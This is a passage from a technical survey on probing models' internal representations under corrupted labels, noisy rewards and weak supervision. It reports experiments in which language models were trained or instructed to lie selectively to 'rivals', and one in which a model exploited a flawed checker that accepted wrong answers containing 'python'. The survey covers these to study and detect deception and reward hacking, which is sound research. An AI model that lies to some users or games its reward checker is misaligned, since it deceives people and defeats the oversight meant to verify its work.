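| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
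| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.006 means that the probe fitted on ally trials ranked the rival trials in almost perfectly reversed order, as one would expect if it tracked the required answer. It doesn't show that the model had erased or hidden the truth, because the probe fitted on both kinds of trial ranked every rival trial in the same Gemma models correctly. Mistral never learned to lie selectively. It gave all rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half its answers were false by chance, and the probe fitted on ally trials ranked its rival trials well. Ally trials alone therefore don't determine whether a probe fitted on them will rank rival trials correctly or in reverse.

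The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input carried through the network rather than something the model computed. That probe was also trained on about 700 examples instead of 350, including rival trials with correct labels. The results show that the truth was still decodable, but because Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, they do not show how much of the improvement came from mixing the trials.

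To address the copying problem, Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. A stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the delay suggests that the model computed the inferred bit. But the instructed models lied to rivals only sometimes on this version, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

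Corrupted feedback creates the same ambiguity, although the scores may look different. A probe that tracked the negation rule would score about 0.5 on the negation pairs instead of close to 0, and that score could also be mistaken for a missing target. Jayabahu's remedy is to fit the probe on cases where the two labels differ. This requires trusted labels for inputs that the raters got wrong, which are often the hardest to obtain.

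The problem also arises outside artificial games. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models maths questions and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. A model's judgement usually matches the facts, so a probe meant to detect correctness could be tracking the judgement instead. For each model and subject, Lu used the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers as a probe on the other subject. Lu tested whether the probe tracked correctness or judgement by comparing its scores for wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed and correct answers that it confidently rejected. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, whereas a probe that tracked correctness would have scored below 0.5.

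The result shows that a probe can learn the model's beliefs from labels that record only the facts. It does not show that correctness probes usually fail, because Lu selected these conflicts on purpose. Someone who wants an honest report in the sense of Friedl and colleagues may prefer a probe that learns the model's beliefs. But that probe will repeat any false belief the model holds, and would then miss the target.

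### One probe in many settings

A probe that works in one setting may depend on an incidental feature of that setting. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence requires consistent readings for paraphrases, negations and combinations of statements. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic. They regard all four as matters of degree.

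Negation is a simple test of coherence, and early truthfulness probes failed it. In earlier work by the same two authors, adding negated statements cut probe accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Bao and colleagues argue that the model may be at fault. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with the stronger Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

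Fitting a new probe in each setting can hide such differences or create false ones. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals for the same Llama-3.1-8B model. When he fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each version, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe fitted on one version scored at least 0.875 on all the others, so the low scores don't show that some wordings made the model hide the truth. On one of those versions, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, even though both were perfect on ally trials.

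A fixed probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on stated bits to inferred bits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, but a probe fitted on the inferred bits reached 1.000, so the information was present in a different form. It makes sense to report both results, because the fixed probe tests whether the representation is stable and the new one tests whether the setting contains any decodable representation.

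A claim that a model "represents the truth" also needs to specify the layer. In the models whose final-layer scores were close to 0, probes fitted on ally trials ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations and watch its answers. A common test removes the direction that the probe reads. If the weights w have length 1, the activations h become

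$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

The probe's weighted sum is now always zero. Even if the model's answers stay the same, the model may still have used the information.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the activations contain the same bit twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). If the model reads the second copy, its answers won't change, even though they depend entirely on the bit. If the model reads the first copy, its answers will collapse, even though a new probe could still find the bit. Jiang tested this on networks that track simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested. Whenever Jiang removed a probe's direction and fitted a new probe, the new one was as accurate as the original.

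A stricter method is to fit a probe, remove its direction and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. All of these directions are then removed together while the model is running. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The comparison is essential because removing enough directions of any kind will damage a model. The method cannot rule out that the information survives in a nonlinear form.

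Even when a model uses the information a probe detects, the probe may give most weight to parts of the activations that the model ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on a Gemma model instructed to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, to compare the features the probe weighted most heavily with those that most affected the model's output. Only about 12% of the top features overlapped. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, with 12% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. In one test, nearly all the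 changes were from "true" to "false", so the intervention did not make the model more truthful.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which a model gave a false answer. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction did not restore the true answer on any of the 25 prompts. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored it on 11.

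Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered a model along a direction that predicted correct answers and measured an effect of 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering strength. A random direction had an effect of −0.8 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour. A null result would have been harder to interpret, because *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness was not the best one for steering in any of the three models tested.

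Jayabahu's steering results fit this pattern. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction from the successful probe made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths he tested. Stronger steering produced many more true answers in a Qwen model, but only when the secret bit was 1. The added direction might just have pushed the model towards answering "1", regardless of the truth.

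Sometimes the task itself gives evidence that a model uses the target. A model that always gives rivals the opposite of the secret bit must use the bit, because it could not reliably choose the wrong answer otherwise. But a model that follows the negation rule can answer "contradicts" when it finds the word "not", without working out whether the hypothesis follows. We therefore have more reason to expect a model to represent the target when its errors invert the target than when they replace it with a shortcut. Researchers can study how far this holds after fine-tuning on wrong labels by using the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to err only for one named persona.

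### When the answer is only a threshold away

The scores behind a model's visible answer are worth checking before looking inside the model for a hidden one. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. A linear probe, tested on types of argument not used to fit it, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

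This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was present in the model's own output. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and here it answers "yes" if the margin

$$m = \text{score(yes)} - \text{score(no)}$$

is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions. But it was above zero for all 1,200 problems, and on average 4.6 standard deviations above. Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, a value they chose using other types of argument, and accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins back towards zero.

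The extra benefit of a probe shrank in larger models of the same family. The accuracies below are for a forced choice between "yes" and "no".

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Comparing the probe with the margin helps to locate a fault. If both rank the cases well but the answers are wrong, the threshold is probably misplaced. If the probe ranks them well but the margin's AUROC is near 0.5, the activations contain information that the readout doesn't use. If both AUROCs are near 0.5, there may be nothing to recover, which is roughly what happened when the smallest model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid. A margin can also rank the cases in reverse order. When the 4-billion-parameter model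 had to answer with arbitrary letters, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which changing the threshold could not fix.

The problems were artificial and the models small, so threshold errors could account for a different share of "hidden knowledge" elsewhere. Corrupted feedback also didn't cause this particular error, since the small model already leaned towards "yes" before instruction tuning. But corrupted feedback should have a similar effect when raters mislabel one class more often than another, because the ranking stays the same while the correct threshold moves, as in the blurred photo example.

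The negation rule is harder to repair this way. A model that has copied it might label all negation pairs "contradicts" but still give the entailed ones a slightly higher margin than the contradicted ones. A threshold low enough to classify the entailed pairs correctly could misclassify ordinary pairs. The negation pairs would need their own threshold, and choosing it requires knowing about the rule.

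### When there is no agreed target

All these tests assume that each input has a correct label, but raters sometimes disagree even after careful thought. For example, given the premise about the woman on the loading dock, one rater may accept the hypothesis "The woman is trying to sell something to the men" as the obvious reading, while another objects that they could be discussing the weather. An instruction saying whether "follows" means "must be true" or "is probably true" would settle this disagreement. But if raters hold different values, a clarification of that kind would not settle whether an answer about euthanasia is fair. Their labels can be averaged, but it is not obvious that the average is an uncorrupted target.

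A probe will still return a score for such a case. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to fit and test truth probes on settled, unambiguous facts. For those facts, being true coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or true and believed by most Westerners, so the probe could be tracking any of these. On a contested question these properties no longer coincide, and a score labelled as truth may measure what a certain group believes.

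Jayabahu's ally trials had the same ambiguity, but he could add rival trials because he knew the secret bit. We have no trusted labels for claims such as "humans have free will", one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, so we can't use his solution to tell whether a probe tracks truth or a common opinion. The same is true of normative claims, on which researchers have also tried probes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise probes that allow only two answers, because these force contested or underspecified claims into "true" or "false". They also warn that a probe's labels reflect what the labellers know, which may differ from what the model has learned. A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret, since the model could be uncertain or the probe could be unable to tell the cases apart. Their method adds a third class, "neither", and they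 report that models have a separate internal signal for it.

A third class would at least let a probe abstain, but their evidence does not yet cover real disagreement. Their "neither" examples use invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a place called Marbate. A model could detect that the names are unfamiliar without representing anything about disputes between informed people.

Specifying whose judgement counts is one way to make the question answerable. The target could be what a particular group of raters would say after reflection, or what most raters would say with more time. Each choice defines a different function, and a model may represent several of them at once. A probe can therefore match one group's judgement but not another's, and we cannot determine from the activations which group the feedback should have followed.

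## Networks trained on randomly wrong labels or rewards

A network with enough parameters can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in 2017 by training image networks that memorised completely random labels. In the same year, Arpit and colleagues reported that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions, and Rolnick and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels could still classify new images well, even when randomly labelled examples far outnumbered correct ones.

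Training on partly wrong labels tends to have two phases. The network first learns the pattern that most labels follow, and at this stage it predicts the correct class even for many inputs with wrong labels. Later it memorises the wrong labels too. It then outputs the wrong class for those inputs, but it might still compute the correct one internally.

### Why the correct pattern comes first

Suppose a network has to tell trucks from automobiles. Of 100 truck photos, raters have labelled 80 "truck" and the other 20, picked at random, "automobile". Let p be the probability that the network gives to "truck", and let y be 1 if the label is "truck" and 0 otherwise. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss, each photo pushes the network's score for "truck" by

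$$y - p.$$

At the start, p is about 0.5. The correct labels push the score up by a total of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the wrong ones push it down by 20 × 0.5 = 10. Trucks look alike, so these pushes act largely on the same weights, and the larger upward push makes the network begin to predict "truck" for the mislabeled trucks as well.

When p reaches 0.8, the upward push from the 80 correctly labelled photos (80 × 0.2 = 16) equals the downward push from the 20 mislabelled ones (20 × 0.8 = 16). A network that could use only the features common to all trucks would stop there and answer correctly. But each photo also has its own details, such as a particular cloud or number plate. The correctly labelled photos don't share a mislabelled photo's details, so they don't counteract its push on them, and that push is now four times as strong as a correctly labelled photo's. The network can therefore use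 these details to memorise the wrong labels.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) that both phases, early learning and memorization, occur even in a linear classifier. Their inputs form two clusters and have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. Early in training, the average update moves the classifier towards the correct boundary between the clusters. Once the classifier is close to that boundary, the updates point in other directions, and there are enough of these directions to fit every wrong label.

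Stopping after the first phase would avoid the memorisation, but the network would also stop learning from the correct labels. Liu and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that keeps the network close to its own earlier outputs. For each example, the loss becomes

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \log(1 - p \cdot t),$$

where p is now the list of probabilities for all classes, t is a similar list built from the network's earlier outputs, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The product p · t is close to 1 when both lists confidently favour the same class, which makes the logarithm very negative and so lowers the loss.

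In the truck example, suppose the network now gives "truck" a probability of 0.8, its earlier outputs gave 0.9, and λ is 1. The new term adds a push of 0.49 towards "truck". A correctly labelled photo's push towards "truck" rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and a mislabelled photo's push away from it falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

The extra term only helps if the network's earlier outputs were right. Under the negation rule, the wrong labels all push the network in the same direction and share a feature, the word "not". A network could therefore learn the rule in the first phase, and the extra term would then preserve the error.

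### Human errors are easier to memorise

Early learning works best when labels are flipped at random. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Wei and colleagues counted a photo as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. By this measure, the network memorised people's wrong labels more readily than matching artificial errors, probably because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. If a truck looks like an automobile, the correct labels on real automobiles also push the network towards the wrong answer for the truck.

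Early learning was still useful on these labels. On the hard set, where 40% of labels were wrong, an extended version of Liu and colleagues' method reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. The extended version also uses two networks and mixes training images together, so early learning doesn't account for the whole gain. But the basic version scored 1.6 points higher with human errors than with artificial ones on the same set. This fits Zhu and colleagues' estimate that the most likely human label is wrong on only a few percent of these photos.

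### What image networks still represent

A network's activations can follow the true classes better than its output does. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent label errors at a rate of 45%. After 30 passes through the data, the network still misclassified many training photos, but a two-dimensional map of its last hidden layer placed photos of the same true class together. Their method uses this grouping to take a vote on each photo's label among its nearest neighbours in the activations.

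Li and colleagues tested the activations more directly by training networks until they had memorised almost all the noisy labels, then fitting a linear probe using correct labels for 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probes were more accurate for convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, than for fully connected networks, which lack this structure. Some probes on fully connected networks were less accurate than the networks' own answers.

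They repeated the test on networks trained with DivideMix, a method that treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. The most striking results came from CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels moved to the next class in the list. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Network's own answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer convolutional network | 0.2 | 76.1 |
| 9-layer convolutional network | 0.3 | 68.8 |
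| 4-layer fully connected network | 1.3 | 11.9 |

The convolutional networks' predictions were almost always wrong, but the networks had learned to recognise the classes. If four trucks in five are labelled as the next class, a network has to recognise trucks to predict that label. A few trusted labels are then enough to match the categories it has learned to their correct names. This is possible because the corrupted labels still contain information about the true ones. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that probes did better when the noisy labels contained more of that information.

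Probes recover less when the labels are truly random. With 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels random, the probe on the 18-layer network reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for the network's own answers.

When the wrong labels follow a rule, how well a probe recovers the target depends on whether the architecture suits the target or that rule. In one experiment, the inputs were graphs (points joined by lines) with numbers attached to each point. The target was the largest of these numbers, but some labels instead gave the largest count of lines meeting at any point. Two architectures suited to finding the largest number gave poor answers when many labels were wrong, but probes on their activations cut the error by factors of about 10 and 1,000. A third architecture added up information from neighbouring points, which suits counting lines, and a probe on its activations barely improved on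 its answers.

Li and colleagues also built an image task in which the target was the position of a single pink pixel and the wrong labels were the original photo classes. When every label was wrong, the fully connected and convolutional networks both scored about 10% on the target, which is chance. A probe on the fully connected network still found the pixel's position 99.65% of the time, while a probe on the convolutional network scored 10.15%. The labels seem to have contained no information about the pixel, so the successful probe was probably reading information about the input that the network still retained after training. If so, being able to decode the target does not show that the network had learned it.

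### Mislabeled sums

None of these tests shows whether a network still computes the right answer for the inputs whose wrong labels it has memorised. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined this by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on two tasks.

In the first task, a four-layer network learned to add two four-digit numbers. The training set had 40,000 sums, and in 5% of them the researchers replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, the network was trained to answer 7143 for 3012 + 2473, instead of 5485. In the second task, an eight-layer network answered questions about invented people and relationships, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, the network had to work out that Drew was Adam's mentor and then that Drew had a crush on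 Helen. Again, 5% of the training answers named a random person.

The two phases were very clear in the addition task. Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of the answer, which largely determines whether the network writes the correct sum or the memorised one. By step 4,000 of training, the network predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong labels. By the end it gave the memorised answer on almost all mislabeled sums and the correct one on almost all new sums. Training on the relationship task went similarly, but accuracy on the mislabeled questions never reached 100% before memorisation.

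To see what the trained network computed on the mislabelled sums, they applied its own final output step to the activations of earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, has no weights to fit, so it cannot learn to add. At layer 2 it gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network had thus partly computed the correct answer and then overwritten it.

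The 50% accuracy at layer 2 may reflect only a partial sum that doesn't yet include the carry. The first digit of the answer depends on the two leading digits and on any carry from the remaining digits, but Du and colleagues point out that memorising the sums of leading digits alone would give about 50% accuracy. In the relationship task, a linear probe at layer 5 identified the correct person for just over 30% of the mislabeled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. Both results are far above chance, but neither shows that the network has fully computed the correct answer for every mislabeled input.

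The memorised wrong answers also depended on the correct computation. In the relationship task, the network could in principle have stored a wrong answer with the question without ever identifying the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor. To test this, the researchers repeatedly removed the probe directions for that person until probe accuracy fell below 10%. This made the memorised wrong answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, and reduced correct answers to new questions even more.

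In the addition network, the researchers traced memorisation to small changes in individual neurons. One neuron was strongly active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but its training label was 6108. The neuron's activation on this problem was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern on other problems changed little. When the researchers restored the earlier activations of a whole layer of such neurons, memorisation dropped sharply and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

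The experiments covered only error rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. The main networks were tiny, but a randomly initialised half-billion-parameter model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture showed the same shift from correct to memorised answers across its layers. None of the networks were pretrained, so the study does not show how fine-tuning would affect a model that can already add.

At high enough error rates, there is no pattern left to learn. If every label is random, correct sums are no more common among the labels than other answers, and a network trained from scratch can only memorise. Any ability to add would have to come from earlier training.

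The correct target is easiest to recover when the wrong labels or rewards are random, even at low error rates. The network memorises these errors for particular training examples, so it already answers new questions correctly. Errors that follow a rule can also affect new inputs, and then the readout from the network's internal representations has to change to recover the correct answers.

### Noisy rewards

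In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The checker may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format or accept a wrong one. If it rejects correct answers at random with probability ρ₁ and accepts wrong ones with probability ρ₀, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the same factor as for random label errors. As long as J is positive, training should therefore still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

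Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that this is roughly what happens. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing. The formula does not hold for every model, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed.

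Systematic errors can do far more damage when the model can exploit them. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted such answers only half the time, the model did not exploit the error. Using a reliable checker at every second step prevented the collapse in accuracy, but the model kept writing "python". These results cover only the model's answers, so it might still have represented the correct ones internally.

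### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with various flawed rewards. The results seemed to show that a model could improve without any useful feedback. The table shows the gains on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match an incorrect label | 24.1 |
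| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot have learned the target from them. Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened a behavior the model had already learned in pretraining, which was to reason by writing program code without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which suggests that the gains depended on what each model could already do.

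One proposed explanation for the gains is a bias in GRPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each word fragment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the bias with a limit of 20%. A fragment with a probability of 0.85 can reach its lower limit but not its upper limit, which would be 1.02. Under random rewards, the limits therefore correct the probability only upwards, and likely fragments become more likely. Gupta and Joshi report that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found this bias too small to explain the gains. That paper instead attributes them to the strength of the starting model, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

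### Were the gains real?

Part of the improvement may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers with official or standardised results and argued that the reported baselines were too low. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's blog post about the paper, gives the baseline for this experiment as 49.4% and the official or standardised result as 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards would be about 6.5 points instead of 21.4. The low baseline probably comes from the official chat format, which Wu and colleagues found sharply lowered the model's initial accuracy. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format.

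Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model could do this for any problem. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

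On this view, random rewards helped the model retrieve stored answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that a contaminated model got better at predicting the answers during training but worse at predicting the questions. If the model is reciting answers, we can infer little from its gains about whether it represents a general method for solving such problems.

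But contamination cannot explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems with either correct or random rewards. Neither kind of reward helped much for versions from early in pretraining. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy, and correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The developers then continued training the model on selected, task-focused data. A version from shortly into this stage started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

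To check whether the later model improved more only because it generated better answers to reinforce, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later model, the later model gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. They also replaced the questions with random word fragments. In some runs, training still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt included the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without it, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the model could not have learned arithmetic from the scrambled questions, the training must have made it better at using knowledge or skills it already had.

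The effect of random rewards was unreliable. Only four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain improved greatly. Across twelve versions of the model from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. Identifying the successful runs requires correct answers, so random rewards are a poor elicitation method for anyone without trusted labels.

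The gains therefore come from behaviour the starting model already had or could easily reach, not from a target recovered from the rewards. Mao and colleagues say the change could be as superficial as a better way of choosing the next word. Work on ordinary rewards also finds that much of the improvement is in the model's output. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely but reduces the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

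Correct rewards can sometimes improve a model more than random rewards do. On new calculations that Wu and colleagues generated, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, it stayed near its original score or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations grew from five steps to ten.

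## Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

Raters who know less than the model they rate tend to make mistakes on questions they find hard. Their errors depend on the input, but no one can describe them as simply as the negation rule. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, studied what a strong model learns from such a supervisor. No general-purpose model yet surpassed its human raters, so they used a small language model as the weak supervisor and a much larger one as the strong student.

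### How the experiment works

The researchers split a dataset in two and fine-tune the supervisor on the first half with correct labels. The supervisor then labels the second half, with some errors, and the researchers fine-tune the student on these labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to get the ceiling for the PGR. All the models start as base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning they have had only pretraining. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

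The first task uses 22 public language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and natural language inference, all converted to yes/no questions on which guessing scores 50%. The supervisor's labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yes". In the second task, the model has to find the best next move in a chess puzzle, and the label is the supervisor's preferred move. The third task is reward modelling, with data from the training of ChatGPT's reward models. The "correct" labels in this task are human judgements and may contain errors.

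### What plain fine-tuning recovers

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, although nothing in the training told them which labels were wrong.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
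| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

The largest models' ability to do the language tasks may have been easy to elicit. On many of these tasks, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without any fine-tuning. The PGR doesn't measure this drop, because its floor is the supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student solves 40% and the ceiling is 70%. The PGR is (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.4, even if the student could solve 45% before fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore shows that the student hasn't become a copy of its supervisor, but the weak labels may still have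 made it worse.

### Signs of copied errors

A student that had unlimited data and fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor, including its mistakes, so its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw students moving towards this outcome. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was therefore learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new inputs, rather than memorising individual wrong labels as the networks trained on mislabelled sums did.

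Stopping training when the student scored best on correct labels raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. Real supervisors could not choose this stopping point because they lack the correct labels, but the gains show how much the later training lowered the PGR.

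Theoretical work suggests different reasons for the decline. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small image networks and finds that, with plentiful data, the student corrects many wrong labels early in training, but overtraining can later degrade its performance. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers a student that learned a difficult feature in pretraining that its teacher lacks, and finds that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget it. A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the student has forgotten the target or still represents it but has a readout that now follows the supervisor.

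Students' answers also matched the supervisor's very often. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the student matches, and c the share of its wrong answers that the student matches. Then

$$\text{agreement} = a\,s + (1-a)\,c.$$

The student and supervisor can't both be right more often than the supervisor is right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat at least a third of the supervisor's errors, since (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 1/3. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three kinds of task.

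A student and its supervisor can make the same error without copying, because some questions are too hard for both models. To separate these cases, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model, the student's base model trained on correct labels, got right. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. Their training included an extra loss term that reduces copying, so students trained with plain fine-tuning might do worse.

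The same study shows that students also learn from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Some of a student's success therefore comes from this learning rather than from eliciting what it already represented, and PGR doesn't separate the two.

### Why larger students copy less

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often. This is surprising, because a larger model can fit more complicated patterns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's errors affect a linear student only to the extent that the student's learning method picks them up, and a larger student should pick up more of them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

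The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, describes this in terms of evidence and prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the target, but pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favour of the target. A simple calculation shows how strong this prior would have to be. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions and an ideal reasoner compares two explanations. One is that the labels are the target with 30% random errors, and the other is that they are exactly what this supervisor would say. The second explanation predicts every label with certainty, while the first gives each correct label a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.3. The average question shifts the log odds towards the supervisor by

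$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61.$$

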